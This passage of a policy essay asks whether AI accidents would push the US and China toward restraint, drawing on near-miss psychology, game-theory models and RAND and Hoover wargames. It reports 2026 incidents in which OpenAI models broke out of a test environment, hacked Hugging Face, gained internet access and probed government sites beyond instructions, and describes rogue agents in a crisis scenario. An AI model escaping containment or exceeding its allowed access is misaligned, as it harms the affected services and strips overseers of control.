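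In another experiment, participants operated a Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on through a likely dust storm or stop and wait. Those told that rovers had come through earlier storms undamaged felt the danger was smaller and were much more willing to drive on, even though everyone had received the same figure for the chance of a disastrous wheel failure. These were individuals making imaginary choices. In a government, rival agencies and critics might resist this feeling, but people who want to carry on would welcome the evidence.

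How people describe a near miss can reverse the effect. In later work with Matthew Cronin, Tinsley and Dillon found that people became more cautious if they saw the event as a disaster that almost happened, and less cautious if they saw it as one their system had avoided. The writer Gwern made a similar point about AI after Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved strangely in 2023. A comment on the essay *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes him calling a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". He wrote that someone else would see the same event as a minor bug that engineers can easily patch.

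Frequent small accidents may strengthen the relaxed interpretation. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of life because companies are putting unpredictable agents into already complex, tightly connected systems. Each incident might cost millions or billions of dollars without being a national catastrophe. Jackson argues that a country that copes well with these accidents could eventually overtake the one that built advanced AI first. This is a sensible reason to invest in safety, but it also means that officials in Washington could see an accident in Shenzhen as a sign that China is losing ground.

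### Whose carelessness?

Two governments can agree that an accident was serious and still disagree about what it proves. After Chernobyl, Western nuclear companies pointed out that the Soviet reactor lacked a full containment building and that their own regulators would not have licensed it. They were largely right, which made it easy to conclude that only the Soviets had something to learn. In 1954, after fallout from a US hydrogen bomb test contaminated the Japanese fishing boat *Lucky Dragon*, Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, privately told the president's press secretary that the boat was probably a communist spy ship.

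Both governments could make this kind of argument about AI. If an American model caused the damage, Beijing could say that private companies had rushed it out for profit and that Washington should control them. If the model was Chinese, Washington could say that the developers had copied American capabilities without the safeguards, and use the accident to justify tighter chip controls. Neither argument requires the accuser to slow its own AI development. A government that thinks it is more careful than its rival may even decide that the world would be safer if it won the AI race.

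Responsibility could also be shared. Suppose an American hospital group adapts a freely available Chinese model and the result shuts down hospitals in both countries. The Chinese developer, the American users and whoever removed a safety feature along the way would each have grounds to blame the others. Investigators might never agree on one main cause, and politicians would assign blame before the investigation ended.

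### What followed the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold for longer. Its main competitor, Anthropic, argued instead that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The leading companies did sign a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

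On 20 September, another OpenAI model gained limited internet access during training. The company stopped that training run, then later paused all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The pause ended on 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards, which include keeping models in isolated environments during research and closely monitoring them once its staff use them.

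This was a near miss, and OpenAI took it seriously. The July hack had already embarrassed the company, and lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, so it had more reason for caution than the participants with the Mars rover. It also wanted others to follow. Between the two pauses, Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's support for mandatory American safety rules and for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. During the second pause, the company proposed requiring developers to document their safeguards before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

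OpenAI later described the pause as costly. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains the company's view that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, and that several companies should therefore adopt the same thresholds. The US and Chinese governments face the same difficulty, and they trust each other less than the companies do.

The September incident cannot have prompted the American proposal for an incident channel. The two governments announced the channel on 25 and 26 September, just as the second pause became public. But Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, had already discussed the proposal in New York on 20 September, the day of the incident, according to Dominican Republic Post's *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026). The July hack might have helped, since Bessent spoke of "common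 threats". However, Trump and Xi had already told their officials in May to arrange further talks on AI, so the hack can at most have made those talks more urgent or given them a focus.

The channel is also limited. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Washington had proposed it for incidents serious enough to threaten national security, and the September incident would probably not have qualified. An existing military hotline allows 48 hours for a response, long enough for an AI agent to do a great deal of harm, and American officials have complained that sometimes nobody answers.

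Trump's comments suggest the incidents did not frighten him. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites in unexpected ways* that Trump agreed to share information on AI dangers with Xi and later ruled out "putting on brakes". He said people wanted to stop American progress because the country was far ahead of China. Federal agencies made reassuring and apparently accurate statements about other incidents that summer, in which OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. The Securities and Exchange Commission said the agents had seen no nonpublic information, and the Department of Education found no sign that its systems were affected. Xi was more cautious in public, saying that AI must develop under human control, but he did not commit China to any limits either.

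### What kind of accident could produce a deal

Chernobyl couldn't be hidden for long because its radiation set off alarms in another country. An AI accident inside a company's data centre leaves no such trace. The September incident is public because OpenAI disclosed it, and a developer in either country might keep the next one quiet, by choice or because officials told it to. An accident would probably have to damage systems outside the company before both governments had to deal with it, and damage in both countries would make that more likely.

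The two governments would then have to agree roughly on what had happened. In August 1986 a Soviet delegation gave foreign experts in Vienna a long and unexpectedly frank account of Chernobyl. It put too much of the blame on the operators, and a review in 1992 gave more weight to the reactor's design. The error had little effect on the conventions because everyone already accepted that the explosion was an accident. After an AI accident, the two governments would need at least that much agreement, which is harder to reach when the damage looks like a cyberattack. In the RAND exercises described earlier, players wanted to work closely with Beijing only if a rogue AI was responsible.

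The accident would also have to frighten both leaders without looking like an attack, and few accidents may do both. Four deaths in an American hospital network, as in the multi-company scenario, would not concern Beijing. A disaster that shut down power grids in both countries would, but it would also be the most likely to look like an act of war. Even if an accident did frighten both leaders, that might not be enough to bring them together. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a formal model to argue that warning shots will not slow a winner-take-all race.

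Finally, officials would need a remedy that fitted the accident. After Chernobyl, Sweden complained that Moscow had not warned it, and a duty to warn was the obvious answer. If an AI model escaped and spread abroad, the two governments could similarly agree to alert each other, share what they knew about the model and help to shut down its copies. Even after an accident, agreeing to limit how powerful AI may become would be much harder. Nearly every accident has a fixable immediate cause, such as a gap in a network or a test that engineers skipped. Officials who want to keep racing can fix that cause and carry on, unless investigators find that the model would have escaped another way.

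## Does learning that AI is dangerous weaken the incentive to race?

Even if an accident convinced both governments that advanced AI could ruin them, each would still have to decide whether to slow down without knowing what the other would do. Two recent game-theory models have opposite results on whether such fear weakens the incentive to race. In one, a big enough scare makes mutual restraint stable. In the other, leaders can conclude that a catastrophe would be five times worse than they had thought and still have just as much reason to go first.

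### How a scare can make restraint stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose once, at the same time, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by spending less effort on safety. One country will certainly get AGI first and receive a payoff *A*, while the other receives a smaller payoff *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning, but if only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from misuse of AI, loss of control and war between the great powers.

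Some invented numbers show how this works. Let *A* be 100, *B* 20 and *x* 25%. Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. Winning is worth 80 points more than losing, so the extra chance is worth 20 points. Suppose that before the scare, leaders think unsafe AI would cost each country 10 points. The payoffs are then as follows, with the American one first:

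| Before the scare | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| US is careful | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| US accelerates | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

The United States does better by accelerating whatever China does: it gets 70 instead of 60 if China is careful, and 50 instead of 30 if China accelerates. The same is true for China. Both therefore accelerate and get 50, although each would get 60 if both were careful. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the one in Root's simplest model.

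Now an accident persuades both governments that unsafe AI would cost them 30 points:

| After the scare | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| US is careful | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| US accelerates | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

Accelerating against a careful rival now brings only 50 points, so if both countries are careful, neither gains by changing course alone. Mutual restraint has become an equilibrium. In general, this happens once

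*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

Abraham and colleagues often describe this as the risks outweighing the first-mover advantage, which overstates how large the risks must be. In the example, the winner gets 80 points more than the loser, but accelerating raises the chance of winning by only 25 percentage points. The expected gain from accelerating is therefore 20 points, and any danger above that outweighs it.

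Mutual racing is also still an equilibrium. A country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, however frightened it is, because it gets 30 by racing and only 10 by holding back. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this kind of problem a trust dilemma, and they think a race to superintelligence is already one. In their view, anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should also expect the race for it to make war and loss of control more likely.

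With the second table's numbers, the United States should hold back only if it sees at least a two-in-three chance that China will too. That threshold is the gain from accelerating (20 points) divided by the loss from the danger (30 points). If leaders expected the danger to cause a loss of 100 points, a 20% chance would be enough. Greater fear reduces the trust needed for restraint, but never to zero. This is why Abraham and colleagues think fear will produce cooperation only if each country can verify what the other is doing.

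In a longer version of the game, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and until it does, both countries earn points from ordinary AI progress. Abraham and colleagues find that a longer wait for AGI makes restraint easier to sustain if careful development earns more in the meantime, and harder if accelerating earns more. Suppose each country sticks to one pace until AGI arrives, and both have had the scare. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint breaks down once a country could earn about 1.1 points more per round by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, restraint survives until the difference reaches 10 points. A warning that comes long before AGI could therefore fail to prevent a race if accelerating is more profitable in the short term.

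### Why the danger can cancel out

Tan starts later in the race, when each country must decide whether to deploy AGI first or let the other do so. AGI is worth *V* if it works safely, which it does with probability *π*, and deploying it costs *I*. The country that deploys second gets a share *S* of the value. If the AI fails, both countries suffer a loss of *D*, whichever of them deployed it. The expected payoffs for leading (*L*) and following (*F*) are:

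*L* = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

*F* = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A country prefers to go first if *L* is greater than *F*. But the expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, because following gives no protection from the leader's mistake. Subtracting one line from the other removes it:

*L* − *F* = (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*

Suppose AGI is worth 100 points, has an 80% chance of working safely and costs 10 to deploy, and the follower gets nothing.

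| | Catastrophe costs 200 | Catastrophe costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | 80 − 40 − 10 = 30 | 80 − 200 − 10 = −130 |
| Let the rival deploy | −40 | −200 |
| Advantage of going first | 70 | 70 |

After the scare, a country expects to lose 130 points by deploying AGI, but it deploys anyway because it expects to lose 200 if its rival does. Tan calls these conditions the "suicide region". In the example, going first is better than following once AGI is worth more than 12.5 points. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if AGI is worth more than 62.5 points before the scare, or 262.5 after it. The region between 12.5 points and this higher threshold grows with the danger.

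The result depends heavily on how much of AGI's value the loser receives. Tan sets this share close to zero, expecting AGI to let the winner dominate every field, including the military. If the loser received half the value, neither country would want to go first, because the leader would pay the cost of deployment and gain nothing extra.

Tan concludes that a warning shot alone will not slow the race, since it raises *D*, which does not affect the decision. This conclusion is a little too strong even within the model. A real accident would probably also lower leaders' estimate of *π*, the chance that AGI works safely, which does affect the decision. If they cut that estimate from 80% to 50%, the advantage of going first would fall from 70 points to 40. But the estimate would have to fall to 10% before the advantage disappeared, so this kind of learning weakens the incentive to race without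 removing it.

### Would the rival deploy anyway?

Tan attributes the disagreement with the RAND model to timing. Abraham and colleagues study a choice made before the race begins, while Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. The same cancellation occurs in the right-hand column of both RAND tables, where China accelerates. The United States then faces the danger either way, so accelerating too gains it the same 20 points before and after the scare. The scare changes the American decision only in the left-hand column, where American restraint would prevent the danger, and Tan's model has no equivalent of that column.

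Suppose that if neither country deploys AGI, both get zero. After the scare, the United States still loses 130 points by deploying, but by waiting it loses 200 multiplied by the chance that China deploys. Waiting is better if that chance is below 65%, so Washington needs to be more than 35% confident that Beijing will hold back. As in the RAND model, the required confidence is the gain from going first divided by the expected loss from the danger, here 70/200. Before the scare, the same calculation gives 70/40, or 175%, so even complete confidence would not have been enough.

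The two models therefore use the same arithmetic but differ on whether one country's restraint can lower the total risk or the rival will deploy anyway. Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, where a country that decides not to strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait. Fear of AI would also give leaders a stronger reason to wait if they believed that waiting kept them safe.

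A scare could also change that belief. If power grids failed in both countries and each government could see that the other was alarmed, each would have more reason to expect the other to show restraint. A near miss that only one government knew about would frighten that government without giving it more reason to trust the other.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond more to their rival than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people were paired up to play companies in a technology race. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised the risk that they would lose their earnings if they finished first. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. Players facing 90% chose the unsafe option about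 as often as those facing 60%. Players were more likely to choose it after their opponent had, and tended to choose it more when they were behind.

In this experiment, the risk fell only on the player who took it, so it did not cancel out as it does in Tan's model. It should have deterred players more than a shared danger would, which makes their weak response more surprising. However, Fernández Domingos and Han found the effect of opponents' choices while exploring the data, after their preregistered hypotheses had failed. Playing an online game for about nine rounds is also not much like making a decision as president with months of advice.

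### When a pause pays even if the rival races

Both models also assume that once one country races, the other's restraint does not reduce the danger. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption and argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that wins after pausing for safety has none. Under their formulas, when technological uncertainty is low, a country that pauses against an equally capable racing rival still has about an 18% chance of winning, so its restraint cuts the total risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%.

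A reduction that small is worth the likely loss of the race only if the catastrophe would be extremely bad. For the same two countries, pausing pays once the cost of a catastrophe exceeds the following multiples of the value of a safe win:

| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The loser gets nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser gets 30% of the winner's payoff | 0.8 | 5.9 |

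Many people would rate human extinction far above 8.9, and a leader who agreed should pause even if the rival doesn't. But leaders may not reason this way. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

A country with a clear lead has less to gain by racing, so a lower level of danger is enough to make it stop. Roussel and colleagues find conditions in which the leading country pauses while the country behind races to catch up. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, by contrast, the leading country refuses to stop.

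Even when both countries pause under the "moratorium," one of them eventually builds superintelligence and takes the prize. The result therefore supports slow, careful development more than a lasting ban.

Roussel and colleagues think AI is increasingly seen as dangerous, and they cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. But they add that public alarm has not reliably changed policy. One of their examples is President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

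Root also finds that some kinds of danger can encourage cooperation. The single-round game ends in mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. Root finds possible conditions for cooperation only after adding risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of AGI. If every additional system adds to the danger, holding one back reduces it. But the cooperation Root describes supports non-proliferation, so the United States and China could work together to keep AGI from other countries while still racing each other.

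### If only one side is frightened

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same danger. Suppose instead that the scare raises the American estimate of the harm to 30 points, while China's stays at 10. Whatever the United States does, China still does better by accelerating. The United States can see this, so it accelerates too, and the race continues.

One-sided fear does change the bargaining. Replacing a mutual race with mutual restraint is worth 30 points to Washington but only 10 to Beijing. Chinese negotiators could use that difference to demand something in return for restraint, such as access to better chips.

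Fear can even speed up the race if a government thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium". In the earlier example, suppose American officials believe their AGI has an 80% chance of working safely but China's only 60%. Before the scare, this belief raises the advantage of going first from 70 points to 110. After the scare, the same belief raises the advantage to 270, because letting China go first now looks much more dangerous.

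### Penalties and a better second prize

Tan proposes two ways to change the incentives. The first is a liability that falls only on the country or company that deploys AGI first, so that it does not cancel out. The developer would first put money into an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and would lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. To make the developer as cautious as the two countries' joint interest requires, the liability would have to be 2*D*, because each country stands to lose *D*. Tan accepts that nobody could pay this much for a global catastrophe, but points out that a smaller sum would still help.

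In the example, a liability of 350 points would remove the advantage of going first. Under Tan's formula, the developer incurs this penalty only if the AI fails, which has a 20% chance of happening here. Elsewhere, Tan describes a deposit that the developer loses for any uncertified deployment, whether or not it causes harm, and 70 points would then be enough. Either version could work for companies under one government's law. It is much harder to see who would hold a deposit from the United States or China, or refuse to return it.

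Tan's other remedy is to share the gains from winning, for instance through a treaty that requires the winner to pass on part of them. In the example, the follower would have to receive about 44% of the value to remove the incentive to go first. In the RAND model, raising the loser's payoff from 20 points to anything above 60 would also make mutual restraint stable, even at the level of danger leaders saw before the scare.

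A winner with overwhelming power might break its promise to share, which is the commitment problem again. The loser could keep a decent share without any promise if AGI spread quickly, or if the loser's nuclear weapons still protected it. Evidence for either would make a warning shot more likely to slow the race.

### If each side can check

Inspections would let governments rely less on trust. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause and share the work of monitoring each other. In its illustrative payoffs, a country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 in an open race, and 0.6 if it stays paused while its rival advances. A country that catches the other cheating in time can restart its own programme, leaving the cheat with 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%. Inspections could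 therefore deter cheating without catching most violations, but leaders might reject a system in which two out of three attempts to cheat would succeed.

A pause also becomes harder to police over time. Computing power keeps growing, so a secret programme could catch up faster. In Gan's example, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up if it began at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it began two years later. Inspectors would have to find violations sooner, which costs more. After about 19 months, effective monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that limit to nearly 32 months.

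A scare makes a race look worse, so it should make both governments more willing to accept inspections. But it could also weaken the threat to restart the race, which deters cheating. Gan's example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. If that rose to 60% and nothing else changed, restarting would be worth only 0.4 to a country that had caught its rival cheating, less than the 0.6 it would get by staying paused. A rival that understood this could cheat without expecting a response.

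Tan expects inspections to work best early on, when they can confirm that the other side is years from deploying AGI. Near the end of the race, the trailing country might learn from them that it is about to lose, and deploy an unsafe system to get there first. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a guaranteed share for the loser.

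## What do officials choose in simulated AI crises?

In the game-theory models, whether a frightened government should hold back depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to do the same. No president has yet had to make that judgement after an AI disaster, so researchers use crisis exercises as a substitute. They describe a disaster to people who have worked in government or study it, and record what they recommend.

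RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises last two hours and have 10 to 16 players. The players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Smith and colleagues write that an expert first briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The players then discuss options prepared by their fictional staffs and advise the president. In the second turn the crisis usually gets worse, and they advise the president again. Players need no preparation, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many groups.

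RAND had earlier used the "Day After" method to study nuclear proliferation. Between January and June 1995, it ran an information warfare exercise about a US–Iran conflict six times, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. Girven reports that by the time RAND published its first AGI results in October 2025, it had run nine AGI scenarios a total of 52 times, with more than 1,400 participant-hours of play. He writes that the aim is to prepare for such crises rather than predict them. The number of runs has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

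That aim limits what a forecaster can learn from the results. Note-takers record what the players argue about and which tools they wish they had. Smith and colleagues do not count how many players backed each option, so their exercises are better evidence of what moves people from one response to another than of how often people choose each response.

### Twenty-six deaths and no culprit

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun taking over factories,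 and their goals are unknown.

RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. As described earlier, players wanted to preempt China in places such as the Taiwan Strait if China had launched the attack, but to cooperate with it rapidly if a rogue AI agent had. They thought they could not do both.

But the two responses conflict most when each is carried out in full, and a president doesn't have to start with either. The players listed several measures that made sense whoever was to blame: strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps would leave cooperation with Beijing possible while investigators worked.

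It is unclear whether a president would wait. A Republic of Agora report on cyber crisis games (2025) found that players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind an attack. One player described the need to "hurry up and wait". The players in Robot Insurgency were also unsure whether more attacks were coming, which led them to respond more aggressively and take preventive measures that were themselves disruptive. If attacks continued while investigators still disagreed, a president would feel pressure both to hold back and to act aggressively.

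In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to Biddle (2026) in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, citing CNN. The headline probably overstates the danger, since China might have responded to the boarding of one ship with protests. Still, the military was preparing to use force because of a false report, even without the pressure of 26 deaths.

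In all four runs, once the players knew that AI agents were responsible, they said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI, set up in advance so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat. But they had little trust in China, and also asked for ways to deter it and other states from taking advantage of the emergency.

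Some of the players' ideas for fighting the AI could have undermined the partnership. Their options ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can destroy electronics over a wide area. If Chinese officers saw the United States preparing such a weapon, they might not realise it was meant for the AI.

The exercise also makes cooperation easier than it would be in reality, because the players learn who was responsible from the second briefing. In a real crisis, Beijing would have to believe an American finding that AI agents, possibly built by an American company, had acted alone. Washington would have to rule out that a government had released them on purpose. The players recognised part of this difficulty and asked for better ways to trace an agent's owner and to tell an accident from an attack.

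Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former members of the US government, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. One run included a single government staff member and nine junior analysts, but in the last run all 11 players were current or former officials. In every run, players debated who was responsible and later wanted to work with China, so neither result depended on most of the players being analysts.

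### A Chinese crash programme

RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario, which involves no attack, six times. In it, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that represents AGI and asks the government for direct support.

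Predd and colleagues found that players who worried more about falling behind China than about the threat AI posed to humanity wanted to hinder the Chinese programme or speed up the American one. Players who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

Beliefs about first-mover advantage also influenced how seriously players considered measures that would help American AI but make the relationship with China less stable in a crisis. Players who expected AGI to bring such an advantage wanted to act faster than the government's normal procedures allow. How much time they thought they had depended partly on how they defined AGI.

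This resembles the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, in which leaders weigh the benefits of winning against the danger of an unsafe race. But the players revealed their beliefs and their recommendations in the same discussion, so it is hard to know which came first. Someone who already wanted to confront China would have had a reason to play down the risks of AI.

For a forecaster, it may not matter much whether the players' beliefs or their choices came first. If the two go together, what a president's advisers already think about first-mover advantage and AI safety is a useful clue to how they will react to a capability surprise. The clue would be weaker if the advisers could quickly check the rival's claims. The players wanted the government to be able to do this, because they struggled to judge the technical claims behind both the Chinese timetable and the American company's announcement.

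### Disasters without a Chinese attack

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises that RAND ran with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus generated by an AI model, causing a pandemic. Several states and other groups then race to obtain similar weapons. The exercises provide little direct evidence about China, but they involve a disaster that would threaten every country.

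The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted more intelligence and counterintelligence, and they debated at what point a state's pursuit of such a weapon should trigger a response. Washington could do much of this alone. The rivalry persisted despite the shared threat, because any state that wanted protection from the first virus might also be trying to make the second.

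RAND has used the same method with European governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a developer that the players' own government had funded, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model that had few safety constraints and that anyone could download.

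The attackers in this exercise were criminals, so ministers did not have to consider retaliating against a great power. They still disagreed about whether to share information on the threat with potential adversaries or only with trusted allies. They also concluded that international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. They spent time arguing about whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis before they could respond. The American players in Robot Insurgency did not face that question because their scenario began with 26 deaths.

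### An American accident that kills Chinese sailors

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, a Stanford think tank, helped to design a game in which players know who caused the accident. *AI GONE AWRY Game* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas) dates the game from August 2023 to November 2024. The best account of the results is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which compares the choices of 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with those of language models that are now obsolete.

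The teams advised the American president during a confrontation near the Taiwan Strait between a US carrier group and many small Chinese militia boats. In the first move, they set rules for using a new AI weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfired and killed Chinese militia members. In the second move, the teams recommended a response.

Unlike RAND, the Hoover researchers varied the scenario at random between teams. They varied whether the weapon was accurate and whether its crew was well trained, but neither detail made a significant difference to the rules that teams recommended. They also varied whether the China that teams faced after the accident wanted to escalate or to preserve the status quo, and this did affect what teams chose.

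Because teams were randomly assigned to versions, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the RAND discussions. It is also consistent with the online race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which players seemed to respond more to their opponent than to the level of danger. Even when everyone knows that a machine has failed, the rival's next move may affect the outcome more than technical details about the machine.

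The accident did not make most teams cautious. Of the teams that had chosen aggressive actions in the first move, 94% did so again in the second, and 65% of those that had chosen de-escalatory actions now chose aggressive ones (plus or minus about 15 percentage points). The options ranged from diplomacy and economic sanctions to military strikes and an invasion, and teams could combine several, so an aggressive response did not necessarily involve opening fire.

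The instructions may explain some of this. The president told the teams to prioritize protecting American service members, then limiting damage to the carrier group, then avoiding escalation. A president who put avoiding war first might get different advice.

### Forty-three races to advanced AI

In the game Intelligence Rising, players represent two governments, usually the United States and China, and two technology companies. Over several turns, they choose policies and allocate research, partly in secret, as they race towards AI powerful enough to transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between 2020 and 2024.

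Theft of AI secrets was one of the most common events in these games. Successful thefts late in the game sometimes led to escalation, sometimes to negotiation, and sometimes to no response. In the published scenarios, a detected theft speeds up the race. The wider range of outcomes in the games supports treating what follows a theft as a separate branch point.

In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying its AI. In a few, players used nuclear weapons. Burdette and Demelash, by contrast, expect a state to be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The games may exaggerate the risk that the losing side attacks. Players have victory conditions, and the game ends soon after somebody reaches the most advanced AI, so a player who is about to lose has no future in the game to protect.

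Agreements were rare and usually came late. When teams did agree to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with substantial AI resources cheated, and some agreements ended in cyberattacks or military conflict in the last minutes of the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best chance of a good outcome came from recognising the danger early, building trust over years and adding strong verification.

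No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many players knew a great deal about AI risk, but delaying meant that another team might win. At least ten games had a majority of players who worked in AI development or governance, and five took place at conferences on effective altruism, a movement that takes such risks seriously.

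The evidence behind these patterns is fairly informal. Three people who helped design the game also ran it and wrote the account, and their completed record forms cover only 17 of the 43 games. They had to decide on the spot whether many of the players' actions succeeded, so findings about what players chose are more reliable than those about how the imaginary world responded.

### Does imagining a crisis make cooperation seem likelier?

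*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an online experiment that tested whether thinking about a crisis changes what people expect. The 42 people surveyed came from a chat group connected with LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. About half first read a scenario in which they were president and China's AI had begun rapidly improving itself. China was about to give the system control of its military, and their advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike.

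Everyone then estimated the chance of four kinds of US–China cooperation within the next 100 years:

| Form of cooperation | Without the crisis scenario | After the crisis scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
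| Moving most AI research into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

Those who read the scenario became more hopeful about cooperation. Their estimates rose by five to nine points, and the combined difference was statistically significant (p = 0.040). Yet 38% of the group, roughly eight of about 21 people, authorised the strike on China.

This is weak evidence about real crises. The participants were predicting what two governments might do over a century, and they faced no consequences for their answers. The scenario also ruled out gathering more intelligence, which removed the most obvious reason to wait. Still, the result suggests that the same frightening scenario can make an attack seem more acceptable in the short run while also making eventual cooperation seem more likely.

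### Who plays Beijing?

None of the RAND exercises described here had a live Chinese team. Players could recommend rapid cooperation or a military move near Taiwan without finding out whether or how China would respond. The exercises produced the first American recommendation in a crisis, but the danger of war would depend heavily on the exchanges that followed.

The Hoover game's designers wrote China's response themselves, which is a serious limitation because China's posture was the only one of the three factors they tested that changed the players' choices. In Intelligence Rising, people played China's leaders, and they tended to treat safety at least as seriously as those playing the American government did. But 21 of the 43 games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, eight online and none in China, so the Chinese government's caution in these games may mostly reflect what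 Western players hoped or assumed.

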